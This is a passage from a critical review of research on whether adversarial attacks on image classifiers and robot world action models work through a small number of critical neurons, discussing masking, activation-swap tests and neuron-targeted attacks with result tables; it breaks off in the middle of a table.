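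In one example, an attack made a classifier label an image of an airliner "seashore". Channels in the last layer that detected aeroplanes responded less, and channels that detected beaches responded more. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) later reported that, on average, successful PGD attacks lower the activations of neurons important for the true class and raise those of neurons important for the predicted class.

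Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, plotted the 512 last-layer channels of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, in order of their weight for the correct class. Clean images strongly activated the channels that support that class, whereas attacked images tended to amplify those that count against it. After adversarial training the two patterns were closer, but about 150 channels that count against the correct class, nearly 30% of the layer, were still much more active on attacked images. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing* likewise found that attacked images activate channels more uniformly than clean images do. These averages suggest that attacks change many channels, although a few of the 150 could still account for most of the attack's effect.

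Some of the changes may also be side effects on other classes. In a vision transformer studied in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), an attack that made the model classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

### Masking ten channels

The strongest evidence that a few critical neurons are responsible for attacks' success is in an appendix to the paper by Xu and colleagues. They masked (set to zero) ten of the 2,048 channels, about 0.5%, in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-152, choosing highly sensitive channels that also matched recognisable concepts. They then attacked 1,000 randomly selected test images with PGD, using 10 to 100 steps, and compared the results with those from masking ten random channels and from no masking.

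| Channels masked | Clean images | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 50 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten chosen | 75.9% | 60.1% | 51.5% | 39.7% | 33.6% |
| Ten random | 77.0% | 40.5% | 28.7% | 18.3% | 14.3% |
| None | 78.2% | 41.7% | 31.0% | 18.8% | 15.7% |

Masking the chosen channels raised accuracy under attack by 18 to 21 percentage points and lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.3 points. Masking random channels gave no protection. With 1,000 images, chance typically moves each accuracy figure by about 1.5 points, which is too little to explain the difference between masking chosen and random channels.

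The pattern resembles the case that favours removing channels, in which an attack activates channels that the network hardly needs for classifying clean images. Xu and colleagues proposed masking sensitive channels whose concepts relate to the target label. But because they chose channels by both sensitivity and concept, we can't tell which criterion mattered. A comparison with ten sensitive channels that match no concept would have helped.

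Xu and colleagues also do not give the attack's size limit or say whether it was adaptive (computed anew for each masked network). The attack was probably fairly weak, because the unprotected network kept 15.7% accuracy after 100 steps, whereas PGD at ε = 8/255 reduced the accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' undefended ResNet-18 to zero on ImageNet.

The attack was also still lowering accuracy between 50 and 100 steps, by another 6.1 points with the chosen mask and 3.1 points without any mask. The mask may therefore have slowed the attack more than it blocked it. The results come from one network, and Xu and colleagues call them preliminary. They are good evidence that the choice of which ten channels to remove can matter a great deal, but the attack still fooled the masked network on more than half of the images that the network had labelled correctly.

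### Dividing the effect among neurons

Li and colleagues (2023) built an interactive tool for exploring which neurons in the last convolutional layer are most vulnerable. They decided against ranking neurons simply by how much they change, partly because that ignores the weights in the next layer, and offered two other measures.

The image-perturbation measure copies a small patch of the attacked image into the clean one and records how far the correct class's probability falls, or the wrong class's probability rises. Repeating this across the image gives a map of its vulnerable regions. Each neuron's score is the overlap between the region where it is active and the most vulnerable regions (by default, the top 20% of pixels). The score links neurons to parts of the image, but a neuron that responds to a cat's face scores high if the face is a vulnerable region, even when the neuron's weight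 is close to zero.

The neuron-perturbation measure does take the weights into account. For each neuron, Li and colleagues multiply the activation by its weight in the final layer, then calculate a range of typical values for the correct class and another for the wrong class. The neuron's score is the gap between the two ranges, or zero if they overlap. They found this more stable than comparing the values for one clean image and its attacked version. Its drawback is that it describes a pair of classes more than any particular attack.

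They tested the tool on a ResNet-18 that correctly labelled 8,200 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. A seven-step PGD attack with ε = 8/255 made it misclassify all 8,200. For planes misclassified as cars, the neurons at the two ends of the ranking were 476 and 214. On clean images, neuron 476 responded to the wheels of planes and neuron 214 to the wheels of cars. The attack silenced neuron 476 and made neuron 214 respond to the plane's wheels. For cars misclassified as planes, the two neurons swapped roles.

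A similar pair of neurons appeared in a network trained to recognise scenes. When an attack made the network classify boxing rings as martial arts gyms, a neuron that responded to the ropes became inactive and one that responded to the people in the ring became active. These cases show that an attack can suppress one neuron and promote another, but not that two neurons are enough to cause the error. The final layer only adds up contributions, so Li and colleagues could have calculated each pair's share of the total change, but they do not report it.

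Other cases suggest that many neurons are involved. When an attack made the classifier label a cat as a dog, neuron 403 shifted its response from the cat's face to its feet. It was one of a cluster of 36 neurons that had responded to various parts of the clean image but all responded to the feet, and not the face, in the attacked image.

The network averages each channel over all positions before the final layer, so moving the same activity from the face to the feet leaves that average unchanged. Such a shift in neuron 403 may therefore have had little effect on the label, though Li and colleagues take it as part of the explanation for the error even while the neuron's activation times weight hardly changed. The mask-based score of Xu and colleagues has the same weakness in the last layer, because it counts positions that switch even when the channel's average stays the same.

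Li and colleagues often chose image pairs with unusually large changes in probability, so the cases are illustrations, not a representative sample. Two outside experts assessed the tool, and one suspected that the ranking of neurons would differ somewhat under other attacks. Li and colleagues left that question for future work.

### When the ranking misleads

More seriously, rankings by raw change depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. If one filter's weights and bias in a plain ReLU network are multiplied by 10, and the weights that the next layer applies to its output are divided by 10, every logit stays the same, and so does every adversarial example. Yet by the formula of Zhang and colleagues, the neuron becomes ten times as sensitive and may move from the middle of the ranking to the top.

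Dividing by the clean activation, using a threshold for each channel, or multiplying by the outgoing weight removes this problem. Each also changes what the score measures, so it can change which neurons rank highest.

The strength of the attack can also alter which layers change most. In the ordinary VGG-16 that Zhang and colleagues studied, the average relative change at ε = 1/255 was 5.43 after the twelfth ReLU and 7.36 after the thirteenth. At ε = 2/255 the order reversed, with 20.60 after the twelfth and 11.11 after the thirteenth. These are layer averages, but the same could happen to individual neurons, so a list of sensitive neurons should include the attack and perturbation limit used to produce it.

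Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2019), in *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression*, conjecture that large changes in activation are the main cause of adversarial errors. If so, networks whose activations change less should be more robust. The three researchers score each neuron by its expected absolute change in activation, much as Zhang and colleagues do, and average the scores over the network.

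Their own figures give the idea mixed support. In a VGG-16 trained normally on CIFAR-10, pruning unneeded parts halved the average change, from 0.077 to 0.037, but accuracy under PGD rose only from 13.8% to 14.3%. On handwritten digits, two adversarially trained networks of the same design had almost equal accuracy under attack, 88.0% and 88.3%, although the average change was 0.045 in the first and 0.412 in the second. The networks differed only in that the second began its adversarial training from an already trained network.

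By contrast, the network trained with Madaan and colleagues' method, which combines pruning during adversarial training with a penalty on distortion, had both the smallest change (0.019) and the highest accuracy under PGD (56.2%) of the networks they compared on CIFAR-10. Reducing distortion can therefore accompany robustness. But a ninefold difference in average change came with no loss of accuracy, so the size of the change, without the weights that later layers give it, is a poor guide to the damage it does.

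## Swapping clean and attacked activations to find the causes

A channel's activation can change more than most under attack and still contribute little to the attack's success. Researchers can measure that contribution with the injection and restoration tests, which swap activations between a clean run and an attacked run.

### How a swap works

Coppola and Lee write the injection test as a mixture of a layer's clean channels, h, and its attacked channels, h′:

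h* = m · h + (1 − m) · h′

The mask m is 0 for each chosen channel and 1 for the others. In a layer of four channels, choosing only the second gives m = (1, 0, 1, 1), so h* = (h₁, h₂′, h₃, h₄). A restoration test of the same channel reverses the mask, so h* = (h₁′, h₂, h₃′, h₄′). The rest of the network then turns h* into logits.

Only the chosen channels differ between the mixed run and the clean run, so they must have caused any change in the logits. A ranking cannot support that conclusion, because all the channels can change at once in an ordinary attacked run.

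Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that an intervention such as a swap can show that a component matters without showing what it does. They also treat the choice of unit, such as a single channel, as a hypothesis that needs testing.

Whether a swap tests sufficiency or necessity depends on what the experimenter wants to explain. Heimersheim and Nanda want to explain correct behaviour, so they use restoration to test whether clean activations are sufficient for it and injection to test whether they are necessary. For someone explaining an attack, injection instead tests whether the changes in some channels are sufficient to cause the error, and restoration tests whether those changes are necessary for it.

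Mixing activations may also produce a state that no real image would. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a simple case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the activations for one class fill a circle of radius r, and two images lie on its edge at (r, 0) and (0, r), measured from the centre. Taking one coordinate from each image gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, at a distance of r√2 from the centre. In artificial examples, they show that such a state can activate pathways the network does not normally use, so a swap can seem to confirm a hypothesis for the wrong reason.

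Injection limits this problem somewhat. It applies only part of the attack's change, so the mixed activations are never further from the clean ones than the attacked activations are. But this partial change can point in a different direction from the full change, and later layers may respond to that direction in an unusual way.

### Three channels out of sixteen

Coppola and Lee expected small disturbances to grow as they passed through a network, so they applied the injection test to the first convolutional layer. They trained one network on each of three datasets and attacked each network with Auto-PGD. They used only test images the network had labelled correctly, so accuracy started at 100% in every test.

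| Dataset | Network | Channels in first layer | Channels injected | Largest fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 3s and 7s | Four-layer convolutional network | 16 | 7 | More than 70 points |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 16 | 1 | 19 points |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 16 | 3 | 98 points |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | EfficientNetV2 | 32 | 4 | More than 50 points |

The effect of swapping a set of channels was measured in two ways. The average effect on accuracy is the share of images that the network gets wrong after the swap. The average effect on logits is the average length of the change in the logits, ‖z − z*‖₂, where z and z* are the logits before and after the swap. A single channel's scores are the averages of these effects over all sets of a given size that include it.

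For the two networks with 16 channels, they tested all 65,535 possible sets of channels. EfficientNetV2 has 32 channels, which form more than four billion sets, so they tested only sets of up to four.

In ResNet-20, the worst set of three channels broke the network almost completely, while most of the 560 possible triples had little effect. The search covered every triple, so this comparison is stronger than one with a few random sets. It is good evidence that a small part of this layer can be enough to cause errors.

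The channels that did the most damage alone also did the most damage in triples, but no single channel accounts for the result. Each channel belongs to 105 of the 560 triples, so if one channel were enough to break the network, almost a fifth of the triples would have broken it. Coppola and Lee found only a handful that did. The worst triples therefore probably combine two or three influential channels.

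Channels that cannot flip the label alone can flip it together even when their effects simply add up, as with channels B and C in the earlier four-channel example. So the jump from 19 points with one channel to 98 with three doesn't prove that the channels interact in a complicated way.

The worst three channels were probably not necessary for serious damage. When Coppola and Lee injected seven channels, most of the 11,440 possible sets had large effects on the output. Only 715 of those sets, about 6%, contain all three of the worst channels, so most of the damaging sets lacked at least one of them. Injecting the other 13 channels, which is the same as restoring the worst three, would show whether protecting those three stops the attack, but Coppola and Lee do not report the accuracy for that set.

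The effects were smaller in the other two networks. In the network for handwritten digits, no single channel had a major effect, and serious damage required almost half the layer's channels. Coppola and Lee suggest that this is because the task is simple and the channels carry redundant information. In EfficientNetV2, the worst set of four channels, an eighth of the layer, made the network misclassify more than half the images. Coppola and Lee had expected the larger layer to be more redundant.

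Only one network was trained per dataset, so these differences could reflect the network, the data or the particular training run. The attack on digits was also much larger, with a limit of 0.30 per pixel instead of 8/255 (about 0.03).

### Why other attacks seem to need more channels

Coppola and Lee repeated the ResNet-20 experiment with the Carlini-Wagner attack and with HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the network's outputs. The complete attacks reduced accuracy to 0.37% and 1.86%, respectively. But injecting three channels no longer broke the network, and accuracy fell sharply only when they injected almost all 16. They concluded that these attacks spread their effects more widely.

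Another possible explanation is that the three attacks work through the same channels in similar proportions and differ mainly in strength. The triples that changed the logits most under Auto-PGD also changed them most under the other two attacks, although the changes were smaller.

Auto-PGD uses the full perturbation allowed to push the loss as high as it can. The other two attacks look for the smallest change that produces an error, so they tend to stop just after the label flips. Suppose an image has a clean margin of 2 and three channels always supply 30% of an attack's effect. If a strong attack lowers the margin by 20, those channels supply 6, enough to flip the label. If a minimal attack lowers it by 2.1, they supply only 0.63, which leaves a margin of 1.37. Flipping the label would then take channels that supply more than 95% of the effect.

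If this explanation is right, the number of channels sufficient to cause an error depends partly on how much stronger the attack is than it needs to be to change the label. The figure of three channels would then reflect the attack's strength as much as the network's weakness. Repeating the Auto-PGD experiment with a smaller ε would test this. The correlation alone can't show whether the explanation is right, because the logit measure includes changes to the scores of all classes, and only the margin determines whether the label flips.

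### Do large filters simply pass on larger changes?

Coppola and Lee also found that channels with larger filters, measured by the ℓ₂ norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights), tended to rank as more vulnerable. They attribute this to larger weights amplifying the disturbance in the image more.

*Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration* (Borkar, Heide and Karam, 2019) had already used this idea to rank filters. It ranks them by the sum of each filter's absolute weights, which, as in the linear account, limits how far a disturbance in the input can change the filter's output.

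The limit describes the worst case, but Borkar and colleagues measured changes that followed the ranking well in the first layers of CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, two networks trained on ImageNet. Larger filters do pass on larger changes, which probably explains at least part of the correlation that Coppola and Lee report.

That doesn't weaken Coppola and Lee's result if the claim is only about which channels carry a real attack into the network, because a large filter that passes on a large change is a genuine cause. Showing that later layers are unusually sensitive to certain channels would require injecting changes of equal size into each channel, which they did not do.

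Ranking channels by filter size shares a weakness with ranking them by raw change. Networks such as ResNet-20 normally apply batch normalisation, which rescales every channel after the convolution, so a filter's norm can change without affecting how the network behaves. The evidence for the correlation is also weaker than it looks, because the plots count each channel once for every set size from 1 to 15. For ResNet-20, this produces 240 points from only 16 channels, and those points are far from independent.

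### Restoring half the filters

Borkar and colleagues tested their ranking with the opposite swap. They added a universal perturbation to 1,000 ImageNet training images, one from each class, and replaced the attacked activations of the highest-ranked filters with clean ones. The table gives the accuracy after they restored the top-ranked half of the first layer's filters (48 in CaffeNet and 32 in each of the other two networks).

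| Network | Clean images | Attacked images | Attacked images, top half restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 58% | 10% | 56% |
| GoogLeNet | 70% | 25% | 68% |
| VGG-16 | 69% | 25% | 67% |

Restoring the half of the filters with larger weights recovered about 95% of the lost accuracy in each network, so the attack did little harm when it could act only through the other half.

The result also held in later layers. In VGG-16, restoring the top half of the filters in any one of the second to fifth layers brought accuracy back to at least 84% of its clean level, which means about 58% of images were classified correctly. In CaffeNet, the same change recovered most of the lost accuracy in most layers.

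However, half a layer is many neurons, and such a strong recovery could occur even if the attack were spread evenly across the filters. Suppose an image has a clean margin of 2, the attack lowers it by 3.6, and every filter contributes equally to the drop. Restoring any half of the filters would reduce the drop to 1.8 and leave a margin of 0.2, so the network would label the image correctly. Borkar and colleagues do not report a comparison with restoring a random half, which would show how much of the recovery depends on choosing the right filters.

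They turned the finding into a defence by training small add-on networks to estimate the clean activations, which a real defender doesn't have, from the attacked ones. Each add-on corrects the activations of the top half of the filters in one layer. A classifier gets at most six add-ons and is otherwise unchanged. On ResNet-152, the defence raised accuracy under a universal attack from 27.0% to 76.1%, compared with 79% on clean images.

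Borkar and colleagues also tested the defence with adaptive attacks. After they trained the CaffeNet version further against such attacks, a new universal perturbation changed the label on 42% of images, compared with about 90% for the undefended network. This is a serious test, but it covers only universal perturbations, and an attacker who designs a new perturbation for each image has far more freedom.

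### Restoring one channel at a time

The most direct search for single critical neurons in a large convolutional network is a Stanford student project, Rathi and Yu's *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?* (2024). They used PGD attacks to push each of 256 ImageNet images towards a random wrong class, which reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy from 74% to zero. For each image, they then restored the clean activations of every convolutional channel in the network, one channel at a time.

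They measured each restoration by how much of the attack's effect it undid:

patch effect = (D_restored − D_attacked) / (D_clean − D_attacked)

D is the logit of the original class minus the logit of the target class. An effect of 0 means that restoring the channel made no difference, and an effect of 1 means that it undid the whole change in D.

In one typical image, the average channel had an effect of 0.002 and the best channel 0.208. Across all images, the best channel's effect was about 0.20 above the average channel's. That is large for one channel among thousands, but it usually leaves most of the attack in place. If D is 10 on the clean image and −10 on the attacked one, an effect of 0.2 raises it only to −6, and the network still predicts the target class.

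Rathi and Yu conclude that the attack's effect is localised to a single neuron or a small circuit, meaning a set of connected neurons in different layers, but their results support a weaker conclusion. Their significance test shows that the best channel's effect is above zero, but the largest of thousands of values will almost always be above zero. Most of the circuits they found had two or three neurons, and restoring a circuit undid about 26% of the attack's effect on average. Their search also discarded any neuron whose effect was below 0.1, so it could not have found an attack spread over many small contributions.

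The best channel also varied between images, with 184 different best channels across the 256 images. When Rathi and Yu attacked one image towards 256 different classes, they found 54 different best channels, and when they attacked 256 images towards the same class, they found 87. Both the original image and the target class therefore affect which channel matters most. Even if each attack depended heavily on one channel, repairing a single neuron would not protect the network.

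Of these 256 channels, 254 were in layer 32 or later. Rathi and Yu take this to mean that GoogLeNet processes clean and attacked images similarly in its early layers, but that doesn't follow from restoring single channels. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, a restored component carries the result of a clean run up to that point. Restoring one late channel therefore undoes every earlier disturbance that reached it. Restoring one of the 64 channels in the first layer leaves the other 63 attacked, and later layers can rebuild the error from them.

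Restoring all 64 channels would necessarily undo the attack. Borkar and colleagues found that restoring just 32 was nearly enough to counter a universal perturbation in the same network. Early layers can thus carry an attack even when no single early channel stands out.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives several reasons why restoring clean activations can mislead. A clean value may not fit with the attacked values around it, other parts of the network may do the same job, or the behaviour may depend on many neurons together. The text recommends combining swaps with removal tests and control swaps of unrelated neurons.

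Rathi and Yu also tried to repair the attacked images. They adjusted each one until the best channel's activation came close to its clean value, while changing the image as little as possible. GoogLeNet then labelled about 22% of the images correctly. However, changing the pixels also changes many other channels, and a small adjustment unrelated to the chosen channel can make an attack fail. They do not report trying the same procedure with randomly chosen channels, so the result is weak evidence of how important the best channel was.

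### Early neurons in vision transformers

Work on transformers is a useful comparison because it includes interventions in both early and late layers. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* introduces NeuroShield-ViT, a defence that weakens neurons important only for attacked images, typically to a tenth of their activation, instead of replacing their activations with clean ones. It measures a neuron's importance by multiplying its activation by the gradient.

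The defence raised the accuracy of ViT-B, a transformer, on 100 ImageNet classes from 11.7% to 71.3% under a 100-step PGD attack. Accuracy on clean images fell from 88.0% to 85.7%. Against an attack that makes the network's internal representation of one image match that of another, accuracy rose from zero to 71.6%.

Weakening neurons in only the first layer was enough for high accuracy, while weakening them in only the last layers left accuracy near zero. This fits the idea that the disturbance starts in a small group of neurons and spreads. By the late layers, it may involve too many neurons for this repair to work.

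The experiment is weaker evidence about causes than a swap with a random control. The researchers do not report what happens when they weaken equally many random neurons, or how the defence performs under an adaptive attack. An attack built over many steps may fail after almost any disturbance to the first layer. The results for FGSM, which takes only one step, give some reason to suspect this. The defence raised ViT-B's accuracy only from 68.0% to 72.3%, and two other transformers showed no improvement on the same images.

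### A small set of neurons in robot controllers

The clearest case of an attack acting through a small fraction of neurons comes from outside image classification. In *SteerTrace*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked world action models, which control robots by learning to predict both future video frames and the robot's next movements. For each model, they designed a single perturbation that changed each pixel value by at most 4/255. It pushed the robot's movements towards a chosen target when added to every camera frame. In seven of the eight models, the robot then succeeded at no more than 2% of its tasks.

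Having a target made the effect easy to measure. If T is how much closer the attack brings the movement to its target, and T′ is how much of that remains after a restoration, then the restoration removes a fraction 1 − T′/T of the effect. For example, if T is 0.5 and T′ is 0.1, the restoration removes 80%.

Dai and colleagues looked for critical neurons in 20 layers of the part of each model that processes video. They estimated each neuron's contribution by multiplying its change in activation by the gradient of T, which measures how strongly a small change in that neuron affects T. The same principle applies when multiplying each channel's change by its margin weight in the last layer of a classifier. They then tested the 1,024 highest-scoring neurons on different video frames.

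Those neurons made up 0.36% of the total in these layers. Restoring them removed 72% to 96% of the attack's effect in six of the models, while restoring equally many random neurons removed at most 4%. In every model, restoring the 1,024 neurons that changed most removed far less of the effect than restoring the 1,024 with the highest scores. Because the two sets differed only in how they were chosen, this result supports the main objection to ranking neurons by change alone.

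The same experiment on directions gave a similar result. In each layer, Dai and colleagues found the direction in which the attack changed the activations most. That direction accounted for 41% to 66% of the change, measured by squared length, but keeping only that direction reproduced at most 7% of the attack's effect. The next 15 directions accounted for only 11% to 18% of the change, yet removing them cancelled 96% to 99% of the effect in seven models.

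These figures don't carry over directly to ordinary attacks on convolutional classifiers. A small fraction of a very large network can still be many neurons, and 1,024 is more than the total number of channels in many convolutional layers. Dai and colleagues also used one perturbation for all images and tasks, which makes it more likely that the same neurons matter each time. In four of the models, the shared set removed at least 70% of the effect on each of 50 tasks. Rathi and Yu used a different attack for each image, and most of the best channels also differed from image to image.

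The robot experiments also show that necessity and sufficiency don't always go together. In these models, the part that chooses movements can receive information about the current frame and about the predicted future frames. In one model, OpenWAM-MUT, restoring the information about the future removed 61% of the attack's effect, and restoring the information about the current frame removed 76%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so they can't be separate shares of the effect.

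Injecting only the attacked information about the future into a clean run reproduced 24% of the effect. The same 24% remained after restoring the current frame, because both experiments combine a clean current frame with an attacked future. The attacked future was therefore necessary for most of the effect but far from sufficient to produce it.

Dai and colleagues then changed the attack so that it also had to keep the predicted video close to normal. In three models, including OpenWAM-MUT, the new attack worked almost entirely through the current frame. In the other two of these three models, they compared the critical neurons of the original and new attacks. Restoring one attack's set removed only 16% to 35% of the other attack's effect, whereas restoring an attack's own set removed 91% to 107%. Protecting only the neurons critical to the original attack would therefore have left most of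 the new attack's effect intact.

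## Attacks aimed at a chosen neuron

In a swap, the experimenter sets a neuron's value directly. An attacker can only alter the image, but can choose the alteration to change one internal neuron's value instead of raising the classifier's loss. If this worked as well as an ordinary attack, that might suggest single neurons cause adversarial errors. Suri and Evans report that attacks on one sensitive neuron are nearly as effective as attacks on the full network, but their figures support this for only one of their two undefended networks.

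### How far one neuron has to move

Suri and Evans measure a neuron's sensitivity on an image by Δ, the smallest change to its output that changes the label while every other neuron stays the same. A low Δ means the neuron is sensitive. Unlike the scores based on changes in activation, Δ can be calculated without an attacked image.

For an input to the last layer, the calculation takes one line. Let W[i, c] be the weight from neuron i to class c, and let l be the logits. Adding δ to the neuron's activation adds δ · W[i, y] to the logit of the correct class y and δ · W[i, r] to that of a rival class r. The two classes tie when

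l[y] + δ · W[i, y] = l[r] + δ · W[i, r]

which gives

δ = (l[y] − l[r]) / (W[i, r] − W[i, y])

The required change in the neuron's activation is the margin divided by the difference between its weights for the rival class and the correct class. Suppose the margin is 4 and the weights are 0.7 for the rival class and 0.2 for the correct class. The difference is 0.5, so the activation must rise by 8. If the weights are swapped, the activation must fall by 8, which is impossible if it starts at 3 and is the output of a ReLU, since that output cannot be negative.

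Finding the smallest change means checking every rival class, because the one with the closest score isn't always the easiest to reach. If another class trails by 5 but the weight difference towards it is 1, raising the neuron's activation by 5 is enough.

Δ depends on the arbitrary scale of a neuron's activation, as does a ranking by raw change. To judge whether an attacker could exploit a neuron, we also need to know how much an altered image can change the neuron's activation.

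In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured this for the units just before the last layer of ResNet-50, as part of a comparison with neurons in monkeys' brains. For each unit, they ran 100 searches for the small image change that moved its activation furthest, and kept the best result. They divided this movement by the unit's standard deviation across clean images, and the result averaged more than 10. An attack of this strength could move a unit with a standard deviation of 0.8 by more than 8, enough to flip the label in the example above.

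Units in two adversarially trained networks moved much less. But in an ordinary network, an attacker can easily push a typical unit far outside its normal range, so being able to move a particular neuron does not show that the neuron is unusual.

### One neuron or sixteen attempts

To turn Δ into an attack, Suri and Evans calculate the output that the network would give for the clean image if neuron i alone changed by Δ. They then use gradient descent to look for an altered image x′ whose ordinary output is as close as possible to that one:

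minimise ‖D(x′) − Dᵢ(x)‖₂

Here D is the network and Dᵢ is the same network with neuron i shifted by Δ. A shift of exactly Δ ties the correct class with its rival, so the attack has to overshoot Δ slightly to succeed.

They also try several neurons per image, one at a time, starting with the most sensitive. A "16-neuron" attack is 16 separate attacks, each on a different neuron, and counts as a success if any one of them changes the label.

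The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded under the L∞ limit, which caps the change to each pixel value. The cap was 8/255 for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. PGD used 100 steps and 20 random starts. Some networks were adversarially trained with L∞ attacks, and others with L₂ attacks, which limit the overall length of the perturbation.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | PGD | 1 neuron | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | 16 neurons |
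|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, ordinary | 93.0 | 99.9 | 34.1 | 74.9 | 96.6 | 99.9 |
| VGG-19, adversarial (L₂) | 86.7 | 71.2 | 13.3 | 38.4 | 50.8 | 66.7 |
| VGG-19, adversarial (L∞) | 78.3 | 50.7 | 15.7 | 33.2 | 41.2 | 47.9 |
| VGG-19, sensitivity penalty | 92.9 | 49.5 | 27.4 | 56.9 | 64.6 | 66.9 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 99.9 | 98.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial (L₂) | 57.9 | 66.5 | 34.9 | 48.1 | 50.8 | 52.4 |
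| ResNet-50, adversarial (L∞) | 62.4 | 62.3 | 31.9 | 44.4 | 47.4 | 48.6 |

The one-neuron attack was "nearly as effective" as PGD on the ordinary ResNet-50, where it succeeded 98.1% of the time. It succeeded about a third as often as PGD on the ordinary VGG-19, and between a fifth and just over half as often on the adversarially trained networks. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so many photographs probably have a second class that scores almost as high as the top one, and almost any well-directed change could make the network choose it.

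The rise from 34.1% to 99.9% on the ordinary VGG-19 seems to come from repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 34.1% chance of success, then four, eight and sixteen attempts would succeed 81%, 96% and 99.9% of the time, close to the measured rates of 74.9%, 96.6% and 99.9%. The top 16 neurons therefore seem to be about equally good targets, which is hard to reconcile with one or two critical neurons per image.

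The adversarially trained networks behave differently. For the VGG-19 trained with L∞ attacks, the same calculation predicts 94% success after 16 attempts, but the measured rate was 47.9%. Images that withstood an attack on one neuron evidently tended to withstand attacks on the others.

Differences of one or two percentage points mean little in these results. For the ResNet-50 trained with L₂ attacks, the success rate under an L₂ limit fell from 48.1% with four neurons to 46.0% with eight, which should be impossible if the eight attempts include the same four.

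### A defence that PGD overrated

The "sensitivity penalty" in the table is Suri and Evans's own defence. During training, it discourages the network from giving any neuron very different weights for different classes, and from letting any neuron supply a large share of the evidence for an image. Clean accuracy was 92.9%, almost the same as with ordinary training.

PGD succeeded on the penalised network 49.5% of the time, slightly less often than on the VGG-19 adversarially trained with L∞ attacks. Suri and Evans concluded that the penalised network was more robust against L∞ attacks. But their 16-neuron attack succeeded on it 66.9% of the time, and even the four-neuron version beat PGD. No attack they tried on the adversarially trained network succeeded more than 50.7% of the time. The penalised network was therefore less robust when each network faced the strongest attack tried on it, and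 its robustness was at least 17 points lower than measured with PGD.

PGD had already run for 100 steps from each of 20 starting points, so too few steps or starts are unlikely to explain its failure. The penalty may instead have left PGD without useful gradients. Suri and Evans also found that adversarial images made for an ordinary network often fooled the penalised one. They suspect that the two networks have similar boundaries between classes.

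The neuron attack may have done better simply because it uses a different loss. Its success is a good reason to test defences with more than one loss, but it is weak evidence that particular neurons cause the errors.

### Why the target need not be the cause

When an attack designed to change neuron 7's activation also changes the label, neuron 7 may not have caused the error, because the altered pixels also feed into every other channel. If the activation would have to rise by 8 to change the label on its own but rises by only 2, the other neurons must have caused three quarters of the necessary fall in the margin.

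Suri and Evans's loss makes this more likely because, as written, it compares the network's outputs rather than the neuron's activation. VGG-19's final layer computes ten logits from 512 inputs. At least 502 independent directions of change in those inputs have no effect on the logits, so many activation patterns produce the same output. The altered image can therefore match the desired output without changing the chosen neuron's activation.

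Suri and Evans's results include a case where this probably happened. When they attacked each of the 512 neurons of the adversarially trained networks in order of sensitivity, success fell steadily for about the first 400, as they expected, and then followed no clear pattern. They explain that these last neurons hardly vary across the dataset and that no input is likely to change them by Δ. Yet attacks aimed at them still found adversarial images, so other neurons must have produced those errors.

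The distribution of Δ also gives little support to the idea that only a few neurons are critical. After rescaling, most neurons in the ordinary VGG-19 had fairly low values, so sensitive neurons were common. The adversarially trained network had a similar distribution, although it was much harder to attack.

A simple, direct check in the last layer would be to measure how much the target neuron's activation changed and compare that with Δ. This amounts to an injection test of that one neuron. Suri and Evans do not report this comparison.

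Suri and Evans originally hoped that pruning the sensitive neurons would make a network more robust, but no amount of pruning did so while preserving accuracy. Removing the most sensitive 20% of features, those with the lowest average Δ, lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points and robustness by 3. Removing nearly half of the features, starting with the least sensitive, made almost no difference to either. They saw the same trend in ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

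The formula helps to explain this, because a neuron has a low Δ when its weights for two classes differ greatly, and such a neuron is usually important for telling those classes apart in clean images too. The result is evidence against a fixed list of sensitive neurons that an engineer could safely delete. It doesn't rule out a small set that differs from image to image, because the pruning used averages over the training images. Suri and Evans give no results for removing a random 20%, and do not say whether they recomputed the attack for each pruned network.

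### One generator for each channel

Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, aimed at neurons in the middle of a network and tested whether the resulting images also fooled other networks. They used layer 18 of VGG-16, which has 512 channels. For each channel they trained a generator, a separate network that takes an image and returns an altered version with no pixel value changed by more than 10/255. Generator j learns to maximise

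‖fⱼ(x) − fⱼ(x′)‖²

where fⱼ is the map of activations in channel j. This loss compares activations directly, so the attack really does have to move its target.

The idea came from a flaw in earlier generators that tried to disturb the whole layer. One of these, LTP, strongly changed a single channel and moderately changed a handful of others. It left about 424 of the 512 channels, or 83%, largely unaffected. The eight channels that changed most all responded to similar circular textures, and the altered images contained the same kind of texture.

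An attack on a whole layer can therefore concentrate its changes in a few channels, partly because its loss is a squared distance. Changing one channel by 10 adds 100 to the loss, while changing ten channels by 1 each adds only 10. The loss in an ordinary attack on the class score does not favor concentrated changes in this way, so this finding may not extend to PGD.

Fully training all 512 generators would have taken too long, so Nakka and Alahi trained each one for 15 minutes on about 3% of the ImageNet training images. They tested the generators on another network, DenseNet121, and fully trained the 40 that fooled it most often. They then attacked 41 networks. The table shows how often the predicted label changed, averaged over each group of networks. With 10 or 40 attempts per image, the attack counted as successful if at least one attempt changed the label.

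| Networks attacked | Best earlier generator | NAT, 1 attempt | NAT, 10 attempts | NAT, 40 attempts |
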